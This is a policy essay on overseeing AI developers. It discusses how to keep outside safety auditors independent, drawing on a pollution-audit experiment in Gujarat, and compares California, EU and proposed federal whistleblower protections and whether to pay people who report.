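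If an AI developer also pays its outside auditors, they have much the same problem as Enron's auditor. A large experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce it. Factories there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty factories met the limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator picked each factory's auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

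The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Repeating a pollution reading is much easier than repeating a judgement that a model is safe. But AI companies could copy the common fund and the random choice of auditor straight away.

Several American proposals from 2026 would place evaluators inside the companies, where they could see unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would send government evaluators (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*). California lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed at the companies building the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). The state's governor had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). This reversed an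 earlier decision by legislators, who had removed third-party auditing from SB 53 before passing it (San Francisco Public Press, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

Evaluators who work inside a company for years can come to think like its staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and an internal review after the 2008 crisis found that they had become too deferential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years. AI companies change so fast that two years might be a better limit for their evaluators. Banning evaluators from joining the company soon afterwards would also help, because analysts at the rating agencies were most generous to a company just before they went to work for it.

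### Whistleblower law

*A Right to Warn*, a 2024 letter signed by AI employees, criticized whistleblower laws for mostly covering illegal acts. Whistleblower laws now in force in California and the European Union cover AI employees, and a bill before Congress would too.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection in force since August 2026 | In committee |
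| Who is protected | Employees, with wider rights for some safety staff | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| Lawful safety concerns | Only for those safety staff, and only about catastrophic risks | Generally not | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Telling the public | Not protected | Protected as a last resort | Not protected |

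Under SB 53, any employee can report a breach of the law, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are covered when they report dangers that break no rule. LawAI thinks that could mean anyone who works on security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are left out, although companies often use them to test models. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as too narrow.

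The danger must also be large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Suppose a safety evaluator thinks the company cut its biological weapons tests too short. Any employee could report the breach if the company's framework had promised longer tests. Otherwise, only the evaluator would be protected, and only with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. An evaluator who feared that a chatbot would encourage hundreds of separate suicides would have no protection under this tier, because the deaths would not come from one incident.

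Employees can make protected reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is negligible for a business with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. That could help an employee whom the company left out of a share sale after they complained, since the company's reasons are otherwise very hard to disprove.

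The EU AI Act relies on an older directive to protect whistleblowers. That directive covers more people than SB 53, including colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a report. It also protects someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent. Although it applies to breaches of the law, which sounds narrower than SB 53, it may cover an employee who thinks a risk assessment was inadequate, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. It does not protect someone who thinks the rules themselves are too weak.

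The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, goes furthest in covering concerns about lawful conduct. It covers "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations", and counts failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety as a violation. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could get back their job and double their lost pay if the company retaliated. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants to add protection for workers who go public when other routes fail, and a ban on agreements that discourage reporting.

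Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and 22 groups later wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

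All these laws address only speech. An evaluator who has come to believe that the precautions are adequate has nothing to report, and the laws cannot stop colleagues from ending friendships with an evaluator who does report a concern.

### Paying people to report

Protection can at best keep whistleblowers from ending up worse off, while a reward can leave them better off. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if rewards encourage people to report fraud.

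Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward for reporting. If California paid 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the federal programme for securities violations does, the most anyone could earn by reporting a single breach of SB 53 would be $300,000, because the penalty is capped at $1 million. An evaluator with $10 million in shares would lose more than that if the report cut the share price by 5%. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be far larger, at up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue of $67 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, and a 10% reward would be about $200 million.

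A prize of that size would create the opposite conflict of interest. Someone who stood to win $200 million could come to see a serious breach in ambiguous evidence as easily as a shareholder could come to see none, so outsiders would have reason to discount the report. Rewards can also tempt people to let a problem grow until the fine is bigger, or to bypass a manager who would have fixed it. The securities programme discourages both by paying less to people who delay unreasonably and more to those who report internally first.
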